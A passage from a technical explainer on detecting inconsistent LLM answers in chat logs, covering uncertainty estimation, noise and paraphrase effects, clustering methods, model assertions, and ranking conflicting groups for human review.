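Entropy from a small sample tends to be too low, because rare meanings have not turned up yet. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, treat this like an ecologist's problem of estimating how many species a survey missed. One estimate of the true number of meanings is

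k × n / (n − f₁)

where n is the number of answers, k the number of classes found, and f₁ the number of classes with a single answer. If ten answers fall into four classes and two of those have one member, the estimate is 4 × 10 / 8 = 5, so one meaning is probably missing. McCabe and colleagues combined this with a second estimator and used the result to correct the entropy. The correction reduced the average squared error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset that they tried. For one model on biomedical questions, it fell from 1.64 to 0.78. Groups in a log vary in size, so without some correction, small groups will look more consistent than they are.

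### Mistakes in the sorting

A sorter can wrongly separate answers that agree or merge answers that conflict. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) gives an example of the first error. A model asked for the capital of Australia kept naming Canberra but often added invented history or statistics. A short answer does not entail these additions, so the entropy was near its maximum even though almost all the samples agreed on the city. Extracting the short answer first solved the problem. Putting the question in front of each answer was meant to help the sorter but made it worse. The entailment model had not been trained on text in that format and failed to match even nearly identical answers.

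The shop would have the same trouble with "Yes" and "Yes, within 30 days if you have the receipt". Extracting only the yes or no would count them as the same but discard the time limit. If another customer is told 14 days, the operator needs to extract the time limit too.

Sometimes the right classes depend on the purpose of the question. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others gave it as 1 October 1998. The sorter put these answers in separate classes, so the model appeared uncertain even though its answers were consistent.

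*Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 pairs of answers that a small entailment model had merged and found that 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. The audit covered only merged pairs, so it didn't measure how often the model separated answers that belonged together. On two sets of trivia questions, replacing exact matching with entailment made every agreement-based method slightly worse at detecting errors, by 1.1 to 2.6 AUROC points. Exact matching, after standardizing capitals and punctuation, may therefore be good enough for answers of a few words.

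The two mistakes affect a divergence score differently. If all six headphones answers were yes and the sorter wrongly separated one, 1 − Σ pₖ² would rise from 0 to 0.28, creating a false conflict. If it wrongly grouped one of three noes with the three yeses, the score would only fall from 0.5 to 0.44, and the group would still score high. If there were five yeses and one no, the same mistake would reduce the score to 0 and hide the only no.

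Using a general language model as the judge lets the operator specify which differences matter. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical question answering, told GPT-5-mini to ignore wording and amount of explanation, and to separate answers with different diagnoses or clearly incompatible plans. The study checked a random 50 of the resulting classes by hand and acknowledges that open-ended answers can be sorted in several reasonable ways. Even one way is hard to specify. The study's instructions tell the judge to group answers that recommend the same class of drug and to separate answers that recommend different drugs, so the rules conflict when two answers recommend different drugs of the same class.

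The judge's verdict can also depend on how the operator words such instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) looked at six features of judges' prompts, including how strictly they specify the output format, and found none that consistently raised agreement between different judge models. An operator would therefore do better to check some of the judge's decisions on the shop's own answers, including pairs it labeled as different, than to rely on careful wording alone.

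### Sampling noise and the effect of the input

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a second run on the same message can produce a different answer. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) measured this sampling noise in idea generation. Repeated runs of one model on one prompt accounted for 33.7% of the variance in the number of ideas, while differences between prompts accounted for only 4.2%. Most of the rest came from the choice of model. A researcher who ran each prompt only once could have mistaken much of the noise for an effect of the prompts. Noise probably matters less for questions about a returns policy, because they invite less variety than creative tasks, but the operator would need to measure it to confirm this.

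Suppose that pᵢₖ is the chance that input i gets answer k, and that p̄ₖ is the average of this chance over all inputs in the group. The total disagreement then splits into two parts:

total = 1 − Σₖ p̄ₖ²

within inputs = the average over i of (1 − Σₖ pᵢₖ²)

between inputs = Σₖ Varᵢ(pᵢₖ)

The within-input part is the disagreement between repeated runs of the same message, which is sampling noise. The between-input part is the variance of pᵢₖ across messages, summed over the possible answers. The two add up to the total because the average of pᵢₖ² equals p̄ₖ² plus the variance of pᵢₖ. Romanou and colleagues split the variance in correctness on the same principle, but this version doesn't require correct answers.

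Suppose first that the assistant always answers yes to three of the messages about headphones and no to the other three. The average chance of each answer is 0.5, so the total is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. Each message's answer is predictable, so the part within inputs is 0. The chance of a yes is either 1 or 0, always 0.5 away from its average, so its variance is 0.25. The chance of a no has the same variance, so the part between inputs is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

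Now suppose that the assistant flips a fair coin for every message. The average chances are still 0.5 and the total is still 0.5. But each message now has a disagreement of 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5 with itself, and since all six have the same chances, the variance between them is 0. In practice an operator is likely to find something in between:

| Chance of a yes | Total | Within inputs | Between inputs |
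|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for three messages, 0% for three | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% for three messages, 10% for three | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 50% for all six | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Any of these could leave three yeses and three noes in the log. Six coin flips split evenly 31% of the time and include both results 97% of the time. With one output per message, the observed rate of yeses for each message is always 1 or 0, so the measured variation within inputs is 0 and all the noise looks like an effect of wording. A larger group doesn't help, because each new message also has only one answer, so the operator has to rerun the same messages to separate noise from the effect of wording.

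Even then, some noise leaks into the result. If there are n messages and the operator runs each of them r times, noise adds on average

(within inputs / r) × (1 − 1/n)

to the estimated part between inputs. For six coin-flip messages, that is 0.42 with one run each and 0.04 with ten. Ten runs of six messages mean 60 calls to the model, which is affordable for a few suspicious groups but not for a whole log. The reruns also have to use the same model version, instructions and documents as the original answers. If the shop changed its returns page in the middle of the month, for instance, the conflict might disappear in the reruns although the log recorded it correctly.

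A coin-flip group is still bad for customers, because about half of them get a wrong answer. But the wording didn't cause the errors, so they aren't robustness failures in the sense used here, and rewriting a message in a what-if analysis would only produce another random answer.

The measure of disagreement also has to compare the answers themselves. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) phrased each of 1,500 facts in two ways, ran each version 16 times and compared the share of runs that gave the most common answer. These shares differed by 0.163 on average. Noise could explain a good part of this, since two sets of 16 runs with identical wording will differ by about 0.13 on average if the main answer has a 70% chance. Noise should shrink with more runs, though, and when Matta and colleagues compared six models, sensitivity to phrasing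 rose from 0.438 to 0.508 as they increased the runs from 4 to 16. Their measure would still miss the fixed headphones conflict entirely, because the most common answer has a share of 100% for every message, even though that answer is yes for some messages and no for others.

### Agents that take different steps

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, for example by searching documents before it answers. Its output includes the sequence of actions as well as the final answer, and two outputs can differ in one but not the other. One run of a shop's agent might start by reading the returns policy while another starts by looking up the customer's order, and both might then give the same answer.

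*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) studied the noise in such runs. Agents built on four models answered 200 questions that require combining facts from several documents. They could search for titles, retrieve a text or finish with an answer. Mehta ran every model ten times on each question, 8,000 runs in all, and counted the distinct action sequences in each set of ten. The average count ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Every run in a set had the same input, so all of this variation was within inputs.

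Agents were right more often on tasks they approached consistently. Accuracy was 82% to 87% on tasks with at most two distinct sequences and 41% to 65% on tasks with four or more.

| Model | Accuracy, consistent tasks | Accuracy, inconsistent tasks | Consistently wrong, of all 200 tasks | Consistently wrong, of consistent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 10% | 13% (20 of 155) |
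| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 9% | 13% (18 of 141) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 9% | 15% (18 of 122) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 5.5% | 18% (11 of 61) |

Part of the gap arises because hard questions cause both errors and inconsistency. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, measured by the average accuracy of all four models on each question, the link between consistency and accuracy weakened. It remained statistically significant for GPT-5, Gemini and Llama but disappeared for Claude. On easy questions, Claude was right over 90% of the time whether or not its runs agreed, and the gap was −0.5 points. Mehta attributes this to a ceiling effect, since Claude was consistent and correct on about two-thirds of all tasks, which left little variation to explain.

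Mehta reports that agents were consistently wrong on 5.5% to 10% of all 200 tasks. An operator who sees an agent behave consistently needs the error rate among only the tasks where it was consistent, which is 13% to 18%. Llama has the lowest rate by the first measure and the highest by the second because it was consistent on only 61 tasks. Consistently wrong tasks made up 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's, so rerunning the same input will reveal a smaller share of a steadier model's errors.

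Mehta graded the answers by matching text, and 52 of the 61 consistent cases on hard questions counted as wrong. About 30% of those 52 were right answers in a slightly different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". Text matching caused false splits here too.

Comparing entire runs worked better than comparing early steps. Whether runs agreed on their second action predicted errors hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.60. The best measure for each model, either the entropy of the final answers or the number of distinct sequences, reached 0.62 to 0.78. Counting distinct sequences only suits agents with a few possible actions. In the programming tasks, agents could type any command and runs averaged from about 10 to about 82 steps, depending on the model, so Mehta compared the variation in the number of steps instead.

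Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, but setting it to zero does not always remove the noise. In a smaller test at temperature zero, with 20 questions and five runs each, Claude and Gemini took one path per question, but GPT-5 averaged 1.4 paths and Llama 2.3. Conversely, Gemini at first repeated the same actions in over 99% of runs at a temperature of 0.7, because the service did not fully apply the temperature until Mehta changed a second setting. An operator who reruns messages through a different interface from the one customers use could therefore measure much less noise, or more, than customers experience.

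### Same question, different wording

Faghih and colleagues studied how outputs vary between inputs. They gave 13 models questions from two benchmarks on factual knowledge (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two on mathematics (GSM8K and MATH-500), along with paraphrases of each question. They used deterministic decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token, so that differences in output would come from the wording rather than from chance.

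Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to write the paraphrases and discarded those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. They kept a remaining paraphrase only if GPT-4.1-mini classified it as a request for exactly the same information and an entailment model found that each version entailed the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic decision in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

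Average accuracy usually stayed within 5 points of the accuracy on the original questions and never changed by more than 7.3 points, but up to 47% of the paraphrase sets contained conflicting results. Average accuracy can stay the same when rewording causes a model to get one question wrong that it had right and another right that it had wrong. Qwen-3 1.7B had exactly the same accuracy on the original TruthfulQA questions as when Faghih and colleagues took the most common result across all phrasings, yet the two results differed for 23% of the questions.

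On the factual questions, two outputs conflict if they received different grades, which could be correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer and an "I don't know" therefore conflict, but two different wrong answers don't. A model can also appear stable by declining to answer. Llama 3.1 8B had conflicts in only 4% of its SimpleQA sets, but it got less than 1% of the original questions right and declined to answer nearly all the rest.

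Like the worst-frame score for video, the conflict rate rises with the size of the set, so it is a much stricter test than checking whether two customers get the same answer. GSM8K questions had about eight paraphrases each, or nine wordings including the original. If a model departed from its usual answer on 5% of wordings, independently, 37% of nine-wording sets would contain a conflict.

Small models in the Qwen 3 family, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, had the highest conflict rates. GPT-4.1 had conflicts in 30% of SimpleQA sets, 21% of TruthfulQA sets, 15% of GSM8K sets and 8% of MATH-500 sets. GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, both from 2025, were the newest models in the study. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) likewise found that stronger models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro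 and o4-mini, gave nearly all yeses or nearly all noes to rephrased versions of a question, while Llama 3.1's answers were often split almost evenly. Current models may well have lower conflict rates than those Faghih and colleagues measured.

Imperfect paraphrases explain some of the conflicts too. Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test using only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted as equivalent. The share of questions where the original result differed from the most common one fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed at about 13% for GPT-3.5. Faghih and colleagues reasonably conclude that the overall pattern holds, but the stricter check removed a third to a half of the apparent instability for the better models. Using fewer paraphrases also leaves fewer chances for a conflict, though the average number per question only fell from 8.4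 to 7.3.

These paraphrases are also machine-written, so they may differ from what users write. Faghih and colleagues call their figures a conservative lower bound on the effect of real variation, because users' wording is more diverse. That is plausible, but they did not test it on users' messages. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, point out that paraphrases generated without specific rules may leave out how some groups of people write. They wrote rules for five kinds of rewording and filtered the results automatically. Human annotators judged 93% of the formal rewrites that passed the filters to be valid, but only 43% of the switches between active and passive voice.

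### Why wording changes the output

Liu and Chu offer a mathematical explanation for why prompts with the same meaning can lead to different outputs. A model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer turns it into a new list of numbers, its internal representation. For two prompts with representations h₀ and h₁ at some layer, the gap in log probability is approximately limited by

|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

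The first factor on the right is the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the representation. The second is the distance between the two representations. If either is close to zero, the two prompts must get nearly the same output.

Liu and Chu found that an image classifier they trained moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together over most of its layers. Language models instead moved prompts with the same meaning further apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between two such prompts grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to offset the growing distance, so the limit on how much the two outputs could differ rose. At a distance of 70, the gradient would have to be below 0.01 to guarantee that one prompt's probability for the answer is at most about twice the other's.

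A high limit allows a large difference in output but doesn't cause one, so Liu and Chu also intervened directly. Partway through processing one prompt, they replaced its representation with the other prompt's and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, on multiple-choice science questions, the average gap fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they made the replacement a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 halfway and to 0.73 at three-quarters. With natural logarithms, the last replacement reduced the ratio between the two probabilities from about 12 to about 2. The same pattern held in all 11 models they tested.

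This supports the idea that wording affects the output through differences in the representation. But a later replacement leaves less of the original prompt's processing to influence the result, so some reduction is almost guaranteed. The experiment doesn't show why training leads models to spread equivalent prompts apart. The formula is an approximation for small distances and covers only one token of the output. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters.

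The distances suggest which messages in a group are likely to get unusual answers. In most of the models, typos moved the representation furthest, followed by odd spacing and punctuation, then synonym substitutions. This agrees with Romanou and colleagues' finding that most models lose more accuracy to word-level errors than to paraphrase. Liu and Chu also found that the template around a question, such as "Please answer the following question", usually explained more of the variation in the model's output scores than the question did. The shop's assistant uses the same template for every customer, so the template can't explain conflicting answers unless the shop changed it during the month.

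## Forming groups and deciding which to read first

The algorithm that sorts the log into groups should use only the customers' messages. If the embeddings also covered the assistant's answers, a yes and a no to the same question would lie further apart and might land in different groups. *Monitoring LLM Safety with BERTopic* (Prakash, 2026) embeds each prompt together with its response when grouping chatbot logs, but its purpose is to sort conversations by the kind of safety problem they contain.

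### The main grouping algorithms

The simplest method links two messages whenever their similarity exceeds a threshold, and treats each chain of linked messages as one group. A rare message stays grouped with its close matches, even if it has only one. However, a chain can also group messages that aren't similar enough to link directly. "Can I return opened headphones?" may link to "Can I return opened speakers?", which links to "Can I return opened software?", although the first and last fall below the threshold and may need different answers. An operator can avoid chains by comparing each message only with its nearest neighbours, which is enough to find an anomaly pair.

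An exact search for neighbours compares every message with every other. The shop's 30,000 messages form about 450 million pairs, which one computer can handle. A million messages form about 500 billion pairs, so operators of large systems would normally use an approximate search, which checks only part of the log for each message and misses some neighbours.

k-means is cheaper. The operator chooses the number of groups, k, and the algorithm then works in rounds:

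1. It picks k messages as the first centres.
2. It assigns every message to the nearest centre.
3. It moves each centre to the average of its messages' embeddings.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing.

With 300 groups, each round takes 30,000 × 300 = 9 million comparisons, and a group has 100 messages on average. The six headphones messages would probably share a group with dozens of other questions about returns. Groups of about six messages would require k = 5,000 and 150 million comparisons per round. k-means also assigns every message to a group, so a question unlike any other joins the nearest group even if it fits badly.

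HDBSCAN, a density-based algorithm, finds regions where messages lie close together and leaves the rest ungrouped. For each message a, it calculates core(a), the distance to the m-th nearest neighbour, where m is a small number that the operator sets. It then defines a new distance between two messages:

reach(a, b) = max(core(a), core(b), d(a, b))

Here d is the ordinary distance. Suppose m is 3 and an unusual message lies 0.15 from a headphones message, but the unusual message's third-nearest neighbour is 0.6 away. The new distance is at least 0.6, which keeps the unusual message out of the dense region. The algorithm links messages in increasing order of this distance, building a tree of groups within groups. It discards branches below a minimum size, keeps the groups that persist over the widest range of distances, and labels all other messages as noise.

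These leftovers matter in a search for rare failures. Prakash's example groups 500 conversations with a minimum group size of ten, so the six headphones messages could not form their own group and would end up either as noise or inside a larger group. Prakash also advises marking very small groups as noise, which is sensible for tracking common problems but would discard many of the conflicts an operator is looking for. An operator can look up the nearest neighbours of every leftover message and compare the answers directly, which takes little extra work.

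Hierarchical methods also build a tree, usually by starting with each message as its own group and repeatedly merging the two most similar groups. The operator can cut the finished tree at any level, or stop merging once similarity falls below a threshold, as *LogPilot* (2025) does when it groups requests to online services by their event logs. Rare messages stay in small branches until late in the merging. Building the full tree requires at least comparing every pair of messages, but a variant called BIRCH avoids most of these comparisons by comparing each new message with summaries of the existing groups.

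| Method | What happens to a rare message | Main cost for n messages |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour links | keeps its close matches, however few | about n²/2 comparisons, fewer if approximate |
| k-means | joins the nearest group, even if the fit is poor | n × k comparisons per round |
| HDBSCAN | often becomes noise | a neighbour search for every message, n²/2 at worst |
| Merging hierarchy | stays in a small branch until late merges | at least n²/2 comparisons |
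| BIRCH | opens a new group if it is far from all others | comparisons with group summaries only |

### Broad and narrow groups

The size of the groups probably matters more than the choice of algorithm. Outputs in a broad group can differ even when all of them are correct. Suppose one group contains 200 questions about returning unopened goods, all correctly answered yes, and 200 about returning downloaded software, all correctly answered no. Its divergence score is 0.5, the highest possible for two answers.

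A broad group can also hide a real conflict. Suppose the six headphones messages belong to a group of 400 questions about returns, and the other 394 all get a correct yes. The group has 397 yeses and three noes, so its score is 1 − (0.9925² + 0.0075²), or about 0.015. An analyst who starts with the highest scores may never reach it.

Narrow groups avoid both problems but separate messages that belong together. The six headphones messages form 15 pairs, nine of them conflicting. If the algorithm splits the six at random into three groups of two, only three pairs stay together, and on average 1.8 of these conflict. The loss could be greater in practice because the split is not random. If the assistant refuses customers who write in fragments and accepts those who write full sentences, the embeddings may also differ between fragments and full sentences. A narrow grouping would then put the two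 styles in separate groups, and neither group would contain conflicting answers.

One remedy is to score the groups at several levels of a hierarchy. If the model answers consistently within each of two neighbouring branches but gives opposite answers between them, the operator can add the branches to the reading list as a pair. The operator has to read them to tell whether they contain two different questions, such as one about opened headphones and one about unopened headphones, or the same question in two styles.

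Trying several settings also reduces the risk of relying on a poor one, because small changes in the minimum group size can greatly change HDBSCAN's groups. Prakash recommends experimenting on a sample before processing the whole log.

An operator can check automatically whether the inputs in a group belong together. *CALLIOPE* (2026), which groups chatbot conversations without embeddings, tests this by showing a language model several summaries from one group and one from an unrelated group, and having it pick the odd one out. With six summaries, guessing would succeed one time in six. But a group that mixes conversations about opened and unopened headphones would pass easily if the odd summary was about opening hours. For finding conflicts, it would be better to take the odd summary from the nearest neighbouring group.

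### Groups that need no embedding

Sometimes the operator already knows that several inputs concern the same thing. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) used such knowledge to find errors in video, driving data, television news and heart recordings. A model assertion is a short program that examines a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score when something looks wrong. In one type, the developer supplies a function that gives each output an identifier, a function that lists the attributes that should stay the same for that identifier, and a time limit T. Outputs that share an identifier form a group, without clustering.

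The best-known example is flicker. A car in a traffic video should not vanish and return within T seconds, so the program raises an alarm if the detector finds it in the first and third frames but not the second. The program can't identify cars by number plate in this video, so it gives each new box an identifier and keeps it while the box persists from frame to frame. In television news, the same face in the same scene should keep its name, gender and hair colour. In heart recordings, a diagnosis should not switch to another and back within 30 seconds.

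Kang and colleagues checked 50 random alarms from each assertion by hand. The model had made an error in 96% of the flicker alarms and 88% of those for objects that appeared only briefly. The remaining alarms from these two assertions all came from mistakes in the step that assigned identifiers. The other four assertions were right 98% to 100% of the time. With 50 cases each, a measured 96% is compatible with a true figure of about 87% to 99%. The check also didn't measure how many errors the assertions missed, and the news footage came from segments already known to be problematic.

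The detector had been very confident in some of the errors, up to the 94th percentile of all its boxes, so a monitor that looked only for low confidence would have missed them.

The alarms also provided training data. When a car vanished for a frame, a program filled in its box from neighbouring frames, and when an attribute changed, it substituted the most common value. Kang and colleagues retrained the video detector on 750 flagged frames and 250 random ones. Its mean average precision, a standard score for object detection, rose from 34.4 to 49.9 with no human labelling. The gains were smaller for the driving data (10.6 to 14.1) and for accuracy on heart recordings (70.7% to 72.1%). The original video detector had learned from still photographs, so part of its gain may come from training on footage from the right camera.

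Later work has taken up these checks, mainly in computer vision. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys monitors for systems such as self-driving cars and lists flicker among the consistency checks. Some newer versions learn the expected pattern from data, such as where an object on a production line should be at a given moment, instead of relying on a developer's rule. Researchers also use flicker to measure quality where labels are scarce. *Spatiotemporal Recognition of Abdominal Wall Layers During Optical Trocar Entry* (2026) counts how many times per minute the model's label changes in surgical video, including frames that no clinician has labelled.

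Some recent systems correct the flicker as it happens. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a traffic-sign reader for vehicles that tracks each sign through the video and gives it the most common label from its last five classifications. Once a label has appeared often enough and with enough confidence, the system keeps it until strong evidence contradicts it. This raised accuracy by 10.58 percentage points over labelling each frame separately. *ALBIREO* (Taherin, Cano and colleagues, 2026) fills in an object's predicted position when the detector briefly misses it. Adding this step raised average precision from 0.572–0.578 to 0.617.

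Reducing flicker does not always reduce errors by much. *WASABI* (2026), a system that stabilises a car's map of nearby lanes, reduced changes in boundary labels by 30%, but label accuracy improved only marginally. If a model misreads a sign the same way in every frame, its output never flickers. Automatic correction can also hide conflicts from an analyst, so an operator who wants to search for them later should log the model's outputs before correction.

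Mistakes in the identifiers create false conflicts, much as a bad embedding does. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) measured how often the label at the same point of a drone's image changed between frames. Because the drone was moving, the same point in the image often showed a different spot on the ground. Correcting for this movement lowered the rate from 30.25% to 26.24%, so roughly an eighth of the apparent label changes came from comparing different places.

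The shop has identifiers too. If customers open the chat from a product page and choose "returns" from a menu, the operator can group the answers by product and menu choice. It can also group messages with exactly the same text, so that wording can't explain any disagreement among the answers. Most chat messages have no such identifier, so the operator still needs embeddings to group them.

### Whether failures collect in a few groups

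Reading the worst groups first saves time only if failures are concentrated in a few groups. De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2026), in *TOPOMAP*, tested this on six datasets: handwritten digits, small colour photographs, speech, news articles, road images from a driving simulator and computer-generated images of eyes. TopoMap groups test inputs by their features, without using the model under test, so the same groups can be reused for several models or versions.

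TopoMap tries many combinations of embedding method and grouping algorithm. For algorithms that need the number of groups in advance, it starts with the number of classes and gradually increases it. Each time, it gives every group the most common correct label among its training inputs and measures how well these labels predict the correct labels of the test inputs. It stops when more groups hardly improve the result. An operator with a raw log could not choose the number of groups this way, because the method needs correct labels.

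To choose among the combinations, TopoMap trains a neural network to predict which group each input came from. For each combination, it finds the two groups that the network confuses most, then selects the combination whose most-confused pair is easiest to tell apart. The selected number of groups ranged from 9 for the road images to 138 for the news articles. TopoMap chose k-means on four datasets and BIRCH on two. HDBSCAN was also a candidate but was never selected. Standard measures of cluster quality did not consistently support these choices.

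De Vita and colleagues also asked people to tell the groups apart. Participants saw 15 examples from each of two groups and then assigned new images to one or the other. The 80 completed questionnaires covered digits and photographs, and each contained 15 pairs of groups. For digits, people and the network found the same pairs hard, with a correlation of 0.735 between their accuracies. For photographs, the correlation was 0.351 and not statistically significant. The photographs were so small that people had trouble recognising their contents, and the groups often mixed different kinds of object.

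So the digit groups made visual sense to people, who mentioned boldness and slant as well as the digit itself. But the members of a group can have different correct answers. Many do in the photograph groups, so a model that labelled every image correctly would still show high divergence there.

To test whether failures collect in groups, De Vita and colleagues used mutants, copies of a model with a fault deliberately introduced in training, such as wrong labels or a bad learning rate. They trained the original and each mutant 20 times and found the inputs that the mutant got wrong more often. They then sorted the groups by their share of such inputs and added groups one at a time until the mutant performed significantly worse than the original on the selected inputs. This took about 9% of the test inputs on average. The selected groups revealed the fault 100% of the time, compared with 65%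 for random selections of the same size.

That is weaker evidence than it seems. The groups succeeded 100% of the time because the procedure kept adding groups until they did. It also sorted the groups by failures the researchers already knew about, so the result shows that failures were concentrated in certain groups, but not that anyone could have picked those groups beforehand. The advantage over random selection also varied widely, from about 58 points for digits and news articles to about one point for the eye images.

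Sorting probably accounts for some of the advantage. Even if failures fell at random, some small groups would contain unusually many, and sorting would put these first. The digit results give some idea of how much group size matters. With 90 groups, the mutant did worse on 25% of the selected inputs. When De Vita and colleagues split the groups further by correct digit in a separate comparison, the selections shrank to about three images on average and the share rose to 96%. Sorting small groups doesn't explain all of this rise, since a 9 that sits among 4s is likely to be misread. DeepHyperion, an older tool that groups inputs by hand-defined features, reached 88% under the same sorting. In this fairer comparison, TopoMap's advantage was 8 points.

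The same groups were also selected repeatedly for different faults, and chance is a less likely explanation for this result. The most frequently selected group appeared in the selections for 27% of the mutants for photographs and 68% for digits. Some regions of the data are evidently harder than others for many versions of a model.

For digits, DeepGini found failures at a higher rate than the groups did, 45% against 25%. It measures how undecided a classifier is about a single input by applying the formula 1 − Σ pₖ² to the classifier's output probabilities. An operator who has these probabilities should use them alongside the groups. They would not help with the fixed headphones conflict, where the assistant may be confident in both answers.

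### Ranking two groups

Suppose the shop's log contains two groups with conflicting answers. The headphones group has three yeses and three noes. The voucher group has 400 questions about whether a voucher works on sale items, with 340 yeses and 60 noes. The headphones group has a disagreement of 0.5 and the voucher group 1 − (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.255, so ranking by disagreement puts the headphones first. Ranking by the number of minority answers, 3 against 60, puts the vouchers first. The minority count is closer to the number of customers affected, because if every question in a group has the same right answer, there are at least as many wrong answers as minority answers. The number of conflicting pairs, 9 against 20,400, exaggerates the difference because it grows with the square of the group's size.

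Ranking by disagreement also favours small groups, which can reach extreme scores by chance. If the assistant says no to a random 10% of all messages, whatever the question, a group of two has an 18% chance of an even split, which is the maximum score. A group of six has about a 1.5% chance. A group of 400 will almost never split evenly, and has only about a 0.1% chance of reaching even 60 noes. If the log has 1,000 groups of two, around 180 of them will tie for first place although nothing distinguishes them from the rest.

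A confidence bound reduces this problem. Instead of the observed minority share, the program ranks each group by the lowest share that is reasonably compatible with the data. One standard formula is the Wilson lower bound:

(p + z²/2n − z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed minority share, n is the number of messages, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Yeses and noes | Disagreement | Minority answers | Lower bound on minority share | Bound × messages |
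|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.19 | 1.1 |
| 340 and 60 | 0.255 | 60 | 0.12 | 47 |

Ranking by the bound puts the group of two below the voucher group, but the headphones group still comes first. Multiplying the bound by the number of messages in each group gives a cautious estimate of how many minority answers the group contains. Ranking by that estimate puts the voucher group well ahead.

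The bound does not remove every chance result. In the example with random noes, the true share is 0.10 everywhere, but about 15 of every thousand groups of six would split evenly and still get a bound of 0.19. The formula also assumes that the messages are independent, so if one customer sent the same complaint 50 times, the program should count it once.

Severity enters as a further weight. A simple priority score is

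lower bound × messages × harm of a wrong answer

Suppose the group of six were about doses of a children's medicine, and the operator rated a wrong answer there as 100 times worse than one about vouchers. The medicine group would then score about 113 and the voucher group 47. The number of messages should reflect real traffic, so if the operator analyses only a tenth of the log, each message should count as ten.

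Prakash suggests a weighted score that combines existing warnings, such as flags for toxic language and attempts to bypass safety rules, and recommends reading the groups with the highest scores first. Such a score would miss the headphones conflict, since a polite refusal triggers no flag. The weights are also a matter of judgement. In Kang and colleagues' system, assertions return severity scores, but only their order matters, so a developer doesn't have to decide exactly how much worse one error is than another.

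### Spending a fixed reading budget

An analyst with time to read 200 messages could divide them among the groups in proportion to group size, a traditional rule in software testing. For a log of 30,000 messages, this would allot 2.7 messages to the voucher group and 0.04 to the headphones group. The resulting sample fairly represents the log as a whole, but it misses small conflicts just as random reading does.

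Reading one typical message per group saves more time. *LogPilot* assumes that requests with similar logs share a cause, so it has a language model examine a single representative of each group. This would fail for conflicting answers, because the analyst needs to compare at least two messages per group, one from each side of the conflict. An analyst who can read 200 messages can therefore cover at most 100 groups.

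The most similar yes and no in a group are the most likely to come from customers who asked the same thing. But embeddings handle reversals badly, so one message in the closest pair may say "opened" and the other "unopened". In a large group, a second pair is worth reading before the analyst dismisses the group. Once a pair confirms a conflict, reading more of that group adds less, and the time is usually better spent on the next group.

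The analyst should use some of the budget further down the list, because the ranking may be wrong. Kang and colleagues faced a similar problem in choosing which flagged frames to send to human labellers. Their method divides the first round of labelling evenly among the assertions. In later rounds, it still divides a quarter of the budget evenly, but gives the rest to the assertions whose alarms fell most after the previous round of retraining. Within each assertion, it favours the more severe cases. If no assertion's alarms fall by at least 1%, the method switches to random sampling or to picking the cases where the model's confidence is lowest. On the street video, it reached a set level of accuracy with 40% fewer labels than either alternative.

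Their goal was a better model, so the 40% does not apply to finding conflicts, but the same way of dividing the budget could still work. The shop's analyst could spend 150 messages on pairs from the 75 highest-ranked groups. The other 50 could go to 25 conflicting pairs drawn at random from lower-ranked groups and from leftover messages matched with their nearest neighbours. If 30 of the 75 top pairs contain a wrong answer, the ranking has a precision of 40% among its top 75, the kind of measure that Prakash recommends for checking whether a monitoring system works. If only two of the 25 random pairs (8%) contain one, the ranking is saving the analyst a lot of reading. If ten do (also 40%), the ranking is no better than picking conflicting pairs at random, and the operator should change the ranking rule before the next month's log.

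## How the groups are shown on screen

The display has to let the analyst read the groups quickly in ranked order. The analyst needs to see all the groups, spot those with conflicting answers, open a group, compare its messages and answers side by side, and rerun an edited message.

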